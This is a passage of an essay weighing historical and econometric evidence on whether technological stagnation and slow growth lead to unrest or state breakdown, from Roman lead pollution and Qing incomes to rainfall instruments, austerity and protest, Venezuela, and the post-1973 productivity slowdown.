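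Emissions rose quickly from 17 BC and stayed high until the 160s AD, at nearly four times their level in the last decades of the Republic. They plunged when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, reached the empire in 165. They were lowest during the crisis of 235–284, when civil wars, invasions and another epidemic nearly destroyed the Roman state. Emissions remained low for more than five hundred years.

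Here output clearly declined before the breakdown, by about seventy years, but this was a contraction and not a technological slowdown. Romans still knew how to smelt silver and had not run out of new ways to do it. Miners and many of the people who would have used the coins died or fled. War may also have contributed, because Germanic peoples began attacking across the Danube at about the same time. McConnell and colleagues smoothed their figures over eleven years to reduce the effect of changing winds, so we cannot tell from the ice whether the plague or the fighting affected the mines first. Their estimate of total emissions could be wrong by a factor of two, but that would not change the timing of the decline.

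The same ice shows that political trouble reduced output in earlier centuries. Emissions fell when wars broke out in Spain and southern France, where many of the mines were, and rose again after the fighting stopped. They were low during the civil wars that ended the Republic and reached their highest level in antiquity after Augustus won. This pattern recurred in war after war, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

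Other kinds of evidence give different dates for the Roman decline. *High variability between regional histories of long-term atmospheric Pb pollution* (Longman, Ersek and Veres, 2020) combined 61 lead records from ice, peat and lake beds around the world. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) compared the lead in 19 European peat records with about 7,000 ore samples and counted the matches. *Shipwrecks Database* (Strauss, Wilson and Flohr, 2017) is an attempt to list every known ancient wreck in the Mediterranean, as a rough guide to trade.

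| Evidence | When the decline appears | Precision of the dates |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice | From the 160s | 1–2 years, smoothed over 11 |
| Combined lead records | From about 200, with the largest drop about 425 | Decades or more at many sites |
| Peat and ore matches | Between 50 BC–AD 250 and AD 250–500 | Centuries |
| Shipwrecks | After the first century AD | About a century |

The wrecks cannot establish whether trade began to shrink before the plague. Taken at face value, they suggest that it did, and long before, which makes them the best evidence for opponents of a slowdown. But merchants were replacing clay jars with wooden barrels, which rot and leave little for divers to find. Many wrecks are also dated only as "Roman", and when researchers spread these evenly over the centuries in which they could have sunk, the peak in wrecks moved from the first century BC to the first century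 AD.

The peat index fell by about half, from 122 to 63, and then to about 42 between AD 500 and 1000. Delile and colleagues wrote that the decline in mining was "neither uniform nor abrupt", and linked it to political disruption, a lack of major new mines and epidemics. If they are right, the third-century crisis was partly a cause of the contraction as well as a result of it. The halving is only a rough guide to output, because the index counts chemical matches rather than tons of metal and can fall when lead from several sources mixes in the air.

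The Western Empire fell in 476, three centuries after the drop in the ice record, which is too long a gap for the drop to explain the date. The eastern half had much the same technology and also suffered the plague, but it survived until 1453. None of these series measures how often Romans invented things, so they cannot show directly whether invention slowed before the crisis. Tainter's reading of Rome, which emphasizes the cost of running the empire, does not depend on such a slowdown.

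### Income in China, 980–1850

In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (2018), the economic historians Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Daokui Li estimated China's income per person. They used surviving records to estimate the output of farming, industry and services, then divided the total by the population. Income fluctuated at a fairly high level under the Northern Song (960–1127) and Ming (1368–1644) dynasties. Under the Qing it fell from about $1,100 a year in 1700 to about $600 in 1850, in 1990 prices.

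Song China does not fit the stagnation argument well. It was probably the most inventive society of its time. Its people developed movable type, used gunpowder in war and navigated with the compass. Invaders from Manchuria took the northern half in 1127, and the Mongols conquered the rest in 1279. The states that defeated it quickly adopted its weapons.

There are no income estimates between about 1120 and 1400 or for the middle of the seventeenth century, so we cannot use them to check whether incomes stalled before most of the other dynastic breakdowns. These gaps cover the end of the Song, the Mongol Yuan dynasty that followed it, and the fall of the Ming. Wars and changes of dynasty destroy records, so historians often know least about the economy in the decades that matter for this question.

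Lead pollution fills a little of the gap. Longman and colleagues found that it dropped suddenly in East Asia in about 1375, just after the Yuan fell in 1368. The timing suggests that the breakdown reduced mining, though the new Ming government also restricted mines, which would have reduced pollution even in peacetime. They attributed an earlier decline to unrest that included the An Lushan rebellion of 755–763, in which tens of millions of people may have died. But pollution had already dropped sharply after 500 and again from about 650, when the Tang dynasty was strong, so the rebellion may have prolonged the decline but cannot have started it. The region has far fewer pollution records than Europe, so the dates of these drops are rough.

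Under the Qing, income per person began falling about a century and a half before the great rebellions, by an average of 0.4% a year. The population was growing so quickly that total output must still have risen by roughly three-quarters. The dynasty reached its greatest territorial extent in the middle of this decline and lasted for two centuries after income began to fall. Falling income probably weakened the Qing state, but it is almost no help in predicting when the breakdown would come.

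### Why European economies shrank less often

Averages over a century hide many good and bad years. Broadberry and another economic historian, John Wallis, examined those years in *Growing, Shrinking, and Long Run Economic Performance* (2017), using annual estimates for several European countries that start as early as the thirteenth century. They divided each country's record into years when income per person grew and years when it shrank:

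long-run growth = (share of years growing × average rise) − (share of years shrinking × average fall)

Broadberry and Wallis found that Europe's long-run economic performance improved mainly because economies shrank less often and less deeply, while growth in good years usually slowed. Suppose one economy grows by 4% in half of all years and shrinks by 4% in the other half, so its long-run growth is zero. Another grows by 3% in three-quarters of years and shrinks by 2% in the rest. Its long-run growth is 1.75%, even though it grows more slowly in its good years.

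Better technology alone does not explain this. If it had simply added a percentage point to growth every year, fewer years would have fallen below zero, but the good years would have become better too. Economies must also have become steadier. Broadberry and Wallis considered technology, the move out of farming, population and war as immediate causes, and concluded that the deeper cause was institutional, above all the spread of rules that applied to everyone equally.

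Better data may explain some of the increase in stability. Early estimates rest on fewer goods and records, and random errors would exaggerate both rises and falls. Later figures contain less error, so they would look steadier even if the economy had not changed. The largest falls are unlikely to be errors, however, because chronicles and price records often contain evidence of the same famines and wars.

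The study does not date state breakdowns, so it cannot show whether shrinking economies caused them. But it suggests that the usual economic danger in Europe before 1800 was repeated contraction, which good institutions could limit even when technology advanced slowly.

### Skills lost after the state

The clearest evidence that breakdown can set technology back comes from Britain after Roman rule ended in about 410. Bryan Ward-Perkins described the change in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). Roman Britain had large potteries that sold wheel-made bowls and jars to ordinary households, and its builders worked in brick, tile and mortared stone. During the fifth century all of this disappeared. Potters then shaped pots by hand for well over two hundred years, and nearly everyone lived and worshipped in buildings of timber and thatch. When Benedict Biscop founded a monastery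 at Wearmouth in the 670s, he had to bring masons and glassmakers from Gaul.

Ward-Perkins argued that the skills vanished because the Roman economy had been so specialized. The government paid soldiers and officials in coin, and their spending supported markets in which a potter could make a living by selling to strangers. When the pay stopped, potters lost their customers. They turned to farming and had no reason to train apprentices, so the craft could be lost in a generation. Villagers who had always bought their pots did not know how to build a proper kiln.

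This loss came with the breakdown or soon after it, but archaeologists cannot date it exactly. They usually date Roman pottery by the coins found with it, and few new coins reached Britain after about 402. A kiln that closed in 400 may look the same as one that closed in 430. Some villas and towns were already declining in the late fourth century, so part of the economic contraction may have started before Roman rule ended. But there is no sign that potters or builders had forgotten their techniques by then.

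Greece seems to have lost writing in a similar way after the breakdown of about 1200 BC. Palace scribes had used a script now called Linear B to keep accounts, which nobody needed once the palaces fell. Greeks apparently did not write again until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet about four centuries later. Breakdown destroyed the skills that depended on a palace or an army, but it did not stop invention everywhere. Ironworking spread through the region in the same period.

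These cases also explain how the long-run trend in Seshat's data can rise despite so many collapses. Britain lost stone building, but Gaul kept it, and masons from Gaul could bring it back once the two were in regular contact. A technique was at serious risk of being lost only when everyone who practiced it depended on the same state.

### How little a few cases can prove

Historians have not dated a slowdown in invention before the breakdown in any of these cases. Output fell before the Roman crisis of the third century, and income per person fell before the rebellions against the Qing. In Britain and Greece, skills disappeared during or after the breakdown. The Hittites and the Song fell during or soon after periods of important innovation. Slow invention leaves few traces, so an earlier slowdown could have gone undetected, but the best-dated evidence does not support the view that stagnation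 causes collapse.

Even a decline that came before a breakdown may be a coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that output falls in one decade out of three, independently of politics and of other decades. A historian who looks at the hundred years before any breakdown then has a 98% chance (1 − (2/3)¹⁰) of finding at least one decade of decline. Looking back only twenty years reduces this to 56%. Even with this shorter window, the chance that four breakdowns would all follow a decline is about 10%. This is why the 150-year lead in China is such weak evidence and the precise dates from the Greenland ice are so valuable.

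A better test would start from the declines and count how many led to breakdown. Roman lead emissions also fell in AD 9, after Germanic warriors destroyed three legions and Rome gave up its mines east of the Rhine. Part of that drop is due to geography, since lead from those mines reached Greenland up to five times as readily as lead from southern Spain. But Rome did lose the mines, and the empire still went on to have a century and a half of high output.

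## Economic downturns and unrest in modern statistics

Ancient breakdowns are too few and too poorly dated to show whether falling incomes lead to conflict. But since the middle of the twentieth century, most countries have published yearly output figures, and researchers have counted wars, riots and changes of government for the same years. Economists have used these records to test the third step of the argument, that slower growth leads to conflict. Most, however, have measured the effects of something harsher, such as a drought, a banking crash or a deep cut in public spending.

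### Which came first

Countries with weak growth have more political trouble, but the trouble may be causing the weak growth. Alesina, Ozler and colleagues (1996) estimated the effects in both directions together for 113 countries between 1950 and 1982. They defined instability as the likelihood that a government would fall. Growth was significantly lower in the countries and periods where that likelihood was high, even when they counted only substantial changes of government. Arezki and Fetzer (2019) found a plausible reason. In unstable countries, investment makes up a much smaller share of the economy, while the share of consumption hardly differs, as we would expect if uncertainty about future policy deters investors. They acknowledged that they had not established causation.

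Comparing this year's conflict with last year's growth cannot show that slow growth causes conflict, because investors who expect a war stop investing before it starts. Bad government could also cause both poverty and revolt. Economists therefore look for an "instrument", something that affects growth but has no other connection with conflict. Rain is the best-known example. Where farmers depend on it, a drought lowers incomes, and civil wars do not cause droughts. If fighting becomes more common after dry years, the loss of income is a likely reason.

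### Rain and civil war in Africa

*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) applied this method to 41 African countries from 1981 to 1999. It counted a country as having a civil conflict in any year when fighting between the government and an armed group killed at least 25 people. By this definition, there was a civil conflict in 27% of the country-years in the data.

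They first measured how rainfall affected the economy. When rainfall was 10% higher than the year before, income per person grew by about 0.5 percentage points more. They then measured how conflict responded to only the part of growth that rain could explain. A simpler calculation gives a similar result. The same 10% increase in rain reduced the chance of conflict in the following year by about 1.2 points. Dividing 1.2 by 0.5 implies that each extra point of growth reduced the risk by 2.4 points, close to their full estimate of 2.55. A five-point drop in growth would therefore raise the risk of conflict by more than 12 points, from 27% to about 40%.

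This effect is very large but uncertain. Given the margin of error, a five-point drop could have an effect of anywhere between about 2 and 24 points. Rain explained only a little of the variation in growth, which makes the estimate less reliable. When Miguel and colleagues did not use rain as an instrument, they found no significant relationship between growth and conflict. They thought errors in African income figures had probably hidden it, but conceded that some of their results cast doubt on this explanation.

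The countries in the sample also differed greatly from a rich country whose growth has slowed. Their income per person was shrinking by 0.5% a year on average, so a five-point drop from the average meant a contraction of 5.5%. The model fits a single straight line through good and bad years, so a slowdown from 6% to 5% has the same estimated effect as a fall from zero to −1%. Miguel and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of good and bad shocks. This somewhat supports applying the result to slower growth, but only in countries where a bad harvest leaves young men without work and armed groups are ready to recruit them.

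*Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict*, a 2011 comment by Ciccone with the same title as the original paper, questioned the rainfall result because it relied on changes in rain from the year before. If a region that usually gets 1,000 millimeters of rain gets 1,300 one year and 1,000 the next, the second year counts as a 23% drop, although the rain was normal and the harvest probably was too. Ciccone argued that higher levels of rain went with more conflict. Miguel and Satyanath had already replied that a draft of his comment used faulty code and outdated conflict data, in *Understanding Transitory Rainfall Shocks, Economic Growth and Civil Conflict*.

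A more general objection is that rain may affect fighting other than through income. As a World Bank blog points out, a heavy rainy season in Zambia cuts off whole districts for months, and bad weather makes it harder to assemble a crowd. Miguel and colleagues had found no effect of rain on the extent of usable roads, but the economist Heather Sarsons devised a better test, described in a Harvard blog. She looked at Indian districts downstream from dams, where irrigation makes incomes much less sensitive to rain. If rain worked only through income, it should have had much less effect on riots there, but it predicted them just as well. *Rain, rain, go away* (Mellon, 2025) reviewed 289 studies and listed 194 other ways weather might affect the outcomes that researchers attribute to it. Not all of these matter for African wars, but the rainfall evidence is clearly weaker than it seemed in 2004.

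### Coffee, cocoa and oil

World commodity prices are another instrument. A country that exports coffee becomes poorer when the price of coffee falls, and most exporters are too small to affect that price. Bazzi and Blattman (2014), in *Economic Shocks and Conflict*, tested whether changes in the prices of 65 commodities led to new conflicts in developing countries. They found no effect, even from "large shocks in high-risk nations". Rising prices seemed to make existing wars somewhat shorter and less deadly, but this result was weak.

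Prices did affect incomes, so a weak link between the two cannot explain why Bazzi and Blattman found no effect. In their appendix, they showed that export prices affected growth in income per person more strongly and reliably than rain did. They also reexamined an earlier study by Markus Brückner and Ciccone, which had linked falling prices to African civil wars. That link depended on using only the years since 1983, an older version of the conflict data and a calculation that left out the usual adjustment for small samples.

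*Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) reopened the question with Bazzi and Blattman's own data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007, but calculated each country's export prices differently. Bazzi and Blattman weighted each commodity by its recent share of exports and updated the weights every year, whereas Ciccone kept them fixed. When the weights are updated, unrest itself can produce part of the measured price shock. Suppose that coffee costs 200 throughout and cocoa 100, and that a country exports equal values of each. A weighted index of the kind both studies used gives an export price of 141. If unrest then closes coffee farms and coffee's share falls to 20%, updating the weights lowers the index to 115, although neither price has changed.

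With fixed weights, a fairly large rise in farm prices (one standard deviation) reduced the risk of a new civil war by about 30%. A yearly risk of 2%, for example, would fall to 1.4%. The effect was stronger in sub-Saharan Africa. With yearly weights, the effect was less than half as large in most versions, and not statistically significant. Ciccone counted only civil wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, so the result doesn't cover smaller conflicts.

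Prices of minerals, oil and gas mostly had no significant effect. Ciccone also cites a 2021 review by Blair and colleagues, which combined the results of many studies and found that higher farm prices reduce conflict while higher oil and gas prices increase it. Both raise a country's income, so growth alone cannot explain the reduction in conflict. The usual explanation is that farming employs many of the young men whom rebels would otherwise recruit, whereas oil employs few people and gives armed groups something to fight over. By the same reasoning, the effect of a technological slowdown on conflict would depend more on whether it put poor people out of work than on how much it reduced national income.

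### Spending cuts and protest in Europe

Civil wars are so rare in rich countries that economists studying unrest there have mostly looked at protests and votes. *Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) used the New York Times to count riots, anti-government demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents a year when government spending was rising as a share of gross domestic product (GDP, a country's total output), and about four when the government cut spending by 5% of GDP or more.

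They also estimated the separate effects of spending cuts and growth. The figures below show how many incidents they predict per year in a country of ten million people.

| Spending cut, in points of GDP | GDP grows by 3% | GDP falls by 2% | GDP falls by 5% | GDP falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

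In this table, spending cuts matter much more than growth. A country that goes from 3% growth to a 2% contraction can expect one extra incident every ten years, and that incident may be a peaceful demonstration of a hundred people. Cutting spending by five points instead of one adds nearly three times as many incidents as that. Tax increases had little or no effect. Most of the additional incidents were riots, demonstrations and strikes, not assassinations or attempted coups.

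A government might cut spending because of a slump that was already causing unrest. To deal with this, Ponticelli and Voth used neighboring countries' earlier spending decisions as an instrument, since governments tend to copy their neighbors. This raised the estimated effect of a cut of 2.5 percentage points of GDP about tenfold, from 0.16 to 1.7 additional incidents a year per ten million people. They suggested that the simple comparison understates the harm because governments avoid cuts when they expect unrest. This is possible, but such a large difference between the two methods is also a reason not to rely on the exact size of either estimate.

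Ponticelli and Voth came closest to testing the effect of growth that slows but stays above zero, because they divided growth into a long-run trend and short-run ups and downs. A lasting technological slowdown would lower the trend. In their main estimates, short-run drops in growth significantly increased unrest, but a lower trend did not. When they also included spending cuts in the years before and after, only the trend was significant. In that version, a trend one point lower adds 0.054 incidents a year per ten million people. For a country of 60 million, that is one extra incident about every three years. Slower growth may therefore cause some additional protest, but even the estimate in which the trend was significant implies very little.

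However, the estimates hold public spending constant, and spending might change in a real slowdown. If tax revenue rises more slowly than the cost of pensions and health care, governments may have to make cuts, and Ponticelli and Voth found that cuts cause unrest in democracies but hardly any in autocracies. This is the best evidence so far for Thiel's view that democratic politics depends on growth. But a government that raised taxes, or phased in the cuts over twenty years, would probably face less protest than one that cut spending by 5% of GDP at once.

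They also tested something close to Bostrom's worry about lowered hopes by checking whether people protest more in the year before growth weakens. They found no significant effect and concluded that either expectations of a bad year do not cause unrest or people predict growth badly. The estimate for trend growth was too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect, and a test of expectations one year ahead cannot detect a gradual loss of hope over decades.

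### Voting for the far right

The usual example of hard times destroying a democracy is Germany in the Great Depression. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) examines whether Germany was typical. It finds that extreme right-wing parties gained votes where economies performed badly, and that growth accumulated over several years mattered more than growth in the election year. An economy that shrinks by 5% three years in a row has lost 14% of its output, and voters seem to respond to the whole loss. The effect was greatest in countries with a short history of democracy, in those that had lost the First World War, and where small parties could easily win seats. A VoxEU summary by the same researchers, *Right-wing political extremism in the Great Depression*, concludes that the danger is greatest "where depressed economic conditions are allowed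 to persist".

This emphasis on duration supports the case against a long slowdown, since the political damage could build up even if no single year were very bad. But the elections in the study took place during or near the worst depression of modern times, and democracy was barely a decade old in countries such as Germany.

In *Going to Extremes*, Funke, Schularick and Trebesch (2015) collected the results of 827 elections in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014 and compared the aftermath of 103 banking crises with that of ordinary recessions. In the five years after a financial crisis, far-right parties increased their share of the vote by about 30%, so a party with 10% would rise to 13%. Far-left parties did not gain. Street protests became more common, and crises after the Second World War also left governments with smaller majorities.

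Ordinary recessions had little or no effect on any of this. Financial crises usually cause deeper recessions, which might have explained the difference, so Funke and colleagues looked separately at the worst slumps that did not involve a banking crisis. Income per person fell by an average of 5.8% a year in these slumps, yet the political effects were still much weaker than after a financial crisis. The size of the fall in output therefore does not explain the turn to the far right. Perhaps voters blame bankers and politicians for a crash but not for an oil shock. A mere slowdown seems unlikely to do what a severe slump did not, though one that set off a banking crisis would be more dangerous.

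Extremist parties can also gain votes without the state coming close to breakdown. In Norway, the right-wing populist Progress Party rose from 3.7% of the vote in 1985 to 13% in 1989, after a banking crisis. Norway remained one of the most stable democracies in the world.

### Which governments fall

Downturns may threaten dictatorships more than democracies. *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?* (Burke and Leigh 2010) studied 154 countries between 1963 and 2007, using rain, temperature and commodity prices as instruments for growth. Faster growth made a move toward democracy less likely in the short run, and contractions caused by bad weather had a particularly important effect on the timing of such moves. Many data sets would count the fall of a dictator as instability, but people living under the dictator might welcome it. The objections to the African study also apply to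 the weather-based part of Burke and Leigh's evidence, but they depend less on weather because they also used commodity prices.

Democracies sometimes break down in a slump, and their institutions affect the risk. *Economic Performance, Institutional Intermediation, and Democratic Survival* covers every democracy that existed between 1919 and 1995. Democracies with majoritarian systems, which concentrate power in the winning party, withstood contractions better than those that divided power among many parties, while the power-sharing democracies did better in periods of growth. This gives Thiel's argument some support, because it suggests that bargaining among many groups works best when there is more to share. But the study compares growing economies with shrinking ones, not fast growth with slow growth.

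### Poor countries and rich ones

Civil war is much more common in poor countries, and researchers have two main explanations. James Fearon and David Laitin argued that poor governments have weak armies and few roads, so they cannot suppress a rebellion. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler argued that young men with few prospects have less to lose by fighting. Both explanations concern the level of income rather than its growth. A rich country whose growth fell from 2% to 1% would keep its roads, its army and most of its jobs.

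The evidence on how income changes the effect of a shock is less clear. Miguel and colleagues found that, among African countries, a drop in growth raised the risk of conflict as much in richer and more democratic countries as in poorer and less democratic ones. But the richest of these countries were still poor by European standards, and the method could not be used for industrial economies because rain has no reliable effect on their growth. *On Income, Democracy, Political Stability, and Internal Armed Conflicts*, which covers 139 countries from 1961 to 2011, reports that higher income makes armed conflict less likely, except in countries that are already severely unstable, where it makes conflict more likely. There is no such agreement about unarmed uprisings, and *Economic development and revolutions* (2026) proposes that their relationship with development is curved instead of steadily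 falling.

None of these studies compares the effect of the same shock on the same outcome in rich and poor countries, so they cannot show exactly how much protection wealth gives. The African studies measured deaths in battle, while the European ones measured strikes, demonstrations and votes. That difference is informative, because there was seldom any fighting to measure in Europe, even during the worst downturns since 1945.

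### Venezuela

Scott Alexander's forecast of a world "careening towards Venezuela" assumes that stagnation eventually turns into contraction, which does happen in some countries. *Political Institutions and Output Collapses* follows 123 developing countries between 1971 and 2016 and estimates how likely each is to move between growth, stagnation and collapse in output, and between democracy and autocracy. Stagnation under an autocracy can turn into collapse, and collapses are more likely to deepen there, while democracies are more resilient. Venezuela fits this pattern, since its government became steadily more authoritarian before and during its economic collapse.

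Between 2013 and 2020 Venezuela's economic output fell by roughly three-quarters, one of the largest collapses ever recorded in a country not at war. Oil provided more than 90% of its export earnings, and the price fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in early 2016. Other oil exporters suffered too, but Venezuela was unusually badly prepared. President Hugo Chávez and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, had spent the income from the oil boom and borrowed heavily. They had fixed prices below the cost of production, seized farms and factories, and restricted access to foreign currency. Chávez had also dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company after a strike in 2002–03, and the company's output later dwindled. When the money ran out, the government printed more, and in 2018 prices rose more than a thousandfold. American sanctions made the crisis worse, but economic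 output had fallen by about half before the United States restricted Venezuelan oil sales in 2019.

Slow technological progress had no part in this. The oil price fell partly because new technology had allowed American companies to extract large amounts of oil from shale.

Venezuela's earlier history is better evidence for people who fear stagnation. Income per person fell between the late 1970s and the late 1990s as oil revenue declined. In 1989 the government raised fuel prices and bus fares as part of an austerity program, and hundreds of people died in the riots and the repression that followed. Chávez, then an army officer, led a failed coup in 1992 and was elected president in 1998. Two decades of decline clearly helped discredit the old parties. But incomes had fallen, not just risen more slowly, and the riots began with austerity, much as Ponticelli and Voth's results would suggest.

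Oil dependence does not always have this effect. Caselli's *Resource windfalls, political regimes* observes that Venezuela's swings between democracy and autocracy closely follow the price of oil, whereas Norway stays democratic and Saudi Arabia autocratic whatever the price. Nigeria, another large producer, has had nine successful coups since independence.

The political result of Venezuela's collapse also doesn't fit the argument. There were huge protests in 2014 and 2017, and the opposition won control of the legislature in 2015. Maduro stripped the legislature of its powers, jailed opponents and kept the army's loyalty. Nearly eight million people left the country, many of whom might otherwise have joined the protests. No civil war broke out, and Maduro held power until American forces captured him in January 2026. An economy can therefore lose most of its output without its people bringing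 down the state, although the state may survive by taking away their freedom.

A slowdown would take a very long time to do comparable damage. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 1% a year and the other by 2%, the slower one will be three-quarters smaller than the faster one after about 140 years. By then, the slower economy will also have quadrupled in size.

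## Decades of slow growth in rich democracies

Studies of droughts and slumps provide little evidence about growth that stays low for decades. The closest modern example began in about 1973, when productivity growth in the rich democracies fell sharply. It stayed low until at least 2019, except for a revival in the United States between 1995 and 2005. The period after 1973 is also the fairest test of Thiel's view that modern democracies depend on fast growth, because voters and governments had become used to it in the 1950s and 1960s.

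### The slowdown since 1973

Labor productivity is output per hour of work, and in the long run hourly pay cannot grow much faster than productivity. The table shows average yearly productivity growth, with figures for the years before 2019 rounded. The two columns cover slightly different parts of the economy, so they are better for comparing periods than continents.

| Period | United States | Western Europe |
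|---|---|---|
| About 1950–1973 | Almost 3% | About 5% |
| 1973–1995 | About 1.5% | About 2.5% |
| 1995–2005 | About 3% | About 1.5% |
| 2005–2019 | About 1.5% | Under 1% |
| 2019–2026 | 2.3% | Well under 1% |

At 3% a year, output per hour doubles in 23 years. At 1.5% it takes 47.

The United States has recently done better. Its productivity growth since the end of 2019 has been slightly above the average of 2.2% since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Europe has had no such recovery. *The Fiscal-Policy Divergence* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) describes a chart from a speech by Isabel Schnabel of the European Central Bank, in which hourly productivity since 2019 has risen by about 17% in the United States, but by only 4.6% in the euro area's industry and 3.6% in its services. *Europe's productivity keeps outpacing the US* (Seth Ackerman, 2026) argues that the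 usual contrast between the two economies rests on flawed price comparisons. But Europe has clearly slowed compared with its own past, which can be measured without converting European prices into American ones.

Slower invention was only one cause of the slowdown. After the Second World War, European economies had grown quickly by adopting American methods, and that growth had to slow as they caught up. Oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, and more people went to work in services, where productivity is harder to raise. Researchers were also getting less from each unit of effort. The period is therefore a better test of the effects of slow growth than of slow invention. Growth also never stopped, and income per person in the United States has more than doubled since 1973.

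### Why growth might make people tolerant

The economist Benjamin Friedman gave the fullest account of how slow growth might harm a democracy in *Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2006). He argued that when living standards rise for most people, a society tends to offer more opportunity, treat minorities and immigrants better, give more to the poor and strengthen its democratic institutions. When living standards stagnate, he argued, this progress stops and often reverses, "sometimes with catastrophic consequences", as he wrote in *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*.

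In Friedman's explanation, people judge their income against what they or their families had in the past and against what others around them have. Everyone can be ahead by the first comparison at the same time, but not by the second. Friedman assumed that the two are substitutes, so that a person who is ahead of their own past cares less about being ahead of the neighbors. Growth would therefore make people less resistant to the progress of others.

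Two made-up formulas show how much depends on the assumption that comparing ourselves with our own past and comparing ourselves with our neighbors are substitutes. Let *P* be a person's lead over their own past and *R* their lead over their neighbors. If satisfaction is √(*P* + *R*), raising *R* from 1 to 4 adds 1 when *P* is 0 but only about 0.4 when *P* is 12, so outdoing the neighbors matters less to someone whose life has improved. But if satisfaction is *P* × *R*, the same rise in *R* adds 3 when *P* is 1 and 36 when *P* is 12, so growth would make people more competitive. Friedman thought there was ample evidence that people make both comparisons, but he called the idea that they are substitutes "simply an assumption".

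In Friedman's account, the rate of growth matters more than the level of income, so rich countries are not immune. Who receives the gains also matters. He pointed out that the median American income failed to keep up with inflation for five years in a row up to 2004, while total output grew by 2.6% a year. By his reasoning, a country with 1% growth and widely shared gains is safer than the United States was in those years. Slow growth should cause trouble only if most people gain nothing from it, or if they compare their lives with the faster progress they had expected.

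Friedman's main historical example was American hostility to immigrants, which he linked to stagnation in the 1880s and 1890s and in the 1980s and early 1990s. He did not claim that the economy drove every change, but some of the exceptions are large. Congress passed its harshest immigration law in 1924, during a boom in which farmers had little share. The Depression of the 1930s, which Friedman's 2005 book treats as the great exception, brought more generosity to the poor. In the 2006 lecture, he expected China to become significantly more liberal and democratic within his lifetime if it kept growing. Chinese income per person has since more than tripled, but the government has become more repressive.

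American attitudes since 1973 also fit the thesis poorly. In Gallup polls, approval of marriage between Black and white people rose from about 30% in the early 1970s to 94% in 2021. Support for same-sex marriage also rose greatly, including during the years of slow growth after 2005. These changes happened despite slow growth, though they might have come sooner if growth had been faster.

### Who thinks in zero-sum terms

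*Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences* (Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this reasoning with a survey of about 20,400 US residents between 2020 and 2023. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements. One was that when one income group becomes wealthier, this usually comes at the expense of others, and the other three concerned ethnic groups, noncitizens and international trade. People who gave a zero-sum answer to one statement tended to give one to the others, and the researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1.

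They also asked respondents how their household income compared with other families' now and in childhood, and how their fathers' and grandfathers' families had compared in their day. For each step respondents had risen above their parents' generation on a five-point scale, their zero-sum index was on average about 0.02 lower, or 0.04 lower after allowing for current income. Even the larger figure is modest, since the typical spread between respondents was 0.22. Moving down the scale was not associated with noticeably more zero-sum thinking.

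This scale measures a family's rank, and growth cannot raise everyone's rank, so the finding is more about social mobility than growth. Chinoy and colleagues got similar results when they measured mobility by occupation. Most families can move up by that measure at once, as they did when farmers' children took office jobs.

Their evidence on growth itself comes from comparing generations. Before 1970, the incomes of the poorer half of Americans grew by 12% to 88% a decade. Since then, the change per decade has ranged from −5% to 14%. People who grew up in the slower period think in more zero-sum terms, but they are also younger, and data from one country cannot separate the effect of age from the effect of growing up in a particular period.

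To separate them, the researchers used answers from about 91,000 people in the World Values Survey, an international poll that asks people to place themselves on a ten-point scale between the views that "people can only get rich at the expense of others" and that wealth can grow enough for everyone. Within the same country, people who had experienced faster growth in their first twenty years gave less zero-sum answers. Each extra percentage point of annual growth lowered the score by 0.0037 on a scale from 0 to 1. If growth fell from 2% to 1% throughout those twenty years, the average answer would move about 0.03 points toward the zero-sum end of the original ten-point scale.

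Good evidence supports the direction that Thiel and Friedman expected, but the effect is very small. Zero-sum beliefs are also linked to positions on both the left and the right. Americans who held them more strongly were more likely to support taxing the rich, universal health care and affirmative action, but also to want less immigration. The most zero-sum Democrats voted for Donald Trump in 2016 at an unusually high rate. These are all ordinary democratic disputes, and the study did not measure violence.

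### Has the West already tried it?

In *We Already Live in a Degrowth World*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) argued that these decades show what an end to growth would be like. He was replying to the degrowth movement, which wants rich countries to reduce output for the sake of the environment. In his view, the West already has something close to degrowth and dislikes it. He argued that the economy became zero-sum as new firms, inventions and scientific breakthroughs became rarer, and he linked this to trade wars, hostility to migrants and a loss of trust. Public trust in the US government fell from 77% in 1964 to 17% in 2019.

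The timing of that fall does not fit the slowdown well. Trust was already down to 36% by 1974, after the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal, so about two-thirds of the decline came before the slowdown had lasted two years. Trust recovered from about 20% in 1994 to over 40% in 2000, as growth picked up, which gives some support to Naudé's view. But he also describes the economy as "essentially fixed or shrinking", which is wrong for these fifty years. The economy kept growing, though slowly, so the period is a weak test of actual degrowth.

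Thiel drew a similar conclusion in an interview with The Harvard Salient (2026). The interviewer asked why stagnation should cause instability, when the economist Joseph Schumpeter had expected innovation to turn people against capitalism. Thiel mostly restated his zero-sum argument, but added that inequality had risen sharply during the slowdown, although people in the 1970s had expected a slower world to be more equal. He thinks inherited wealth will matter more and cause more resentment if stagnation continues. But he doubted that it can last, because budget deficits and student debt are "predicated on a lot of future growth".

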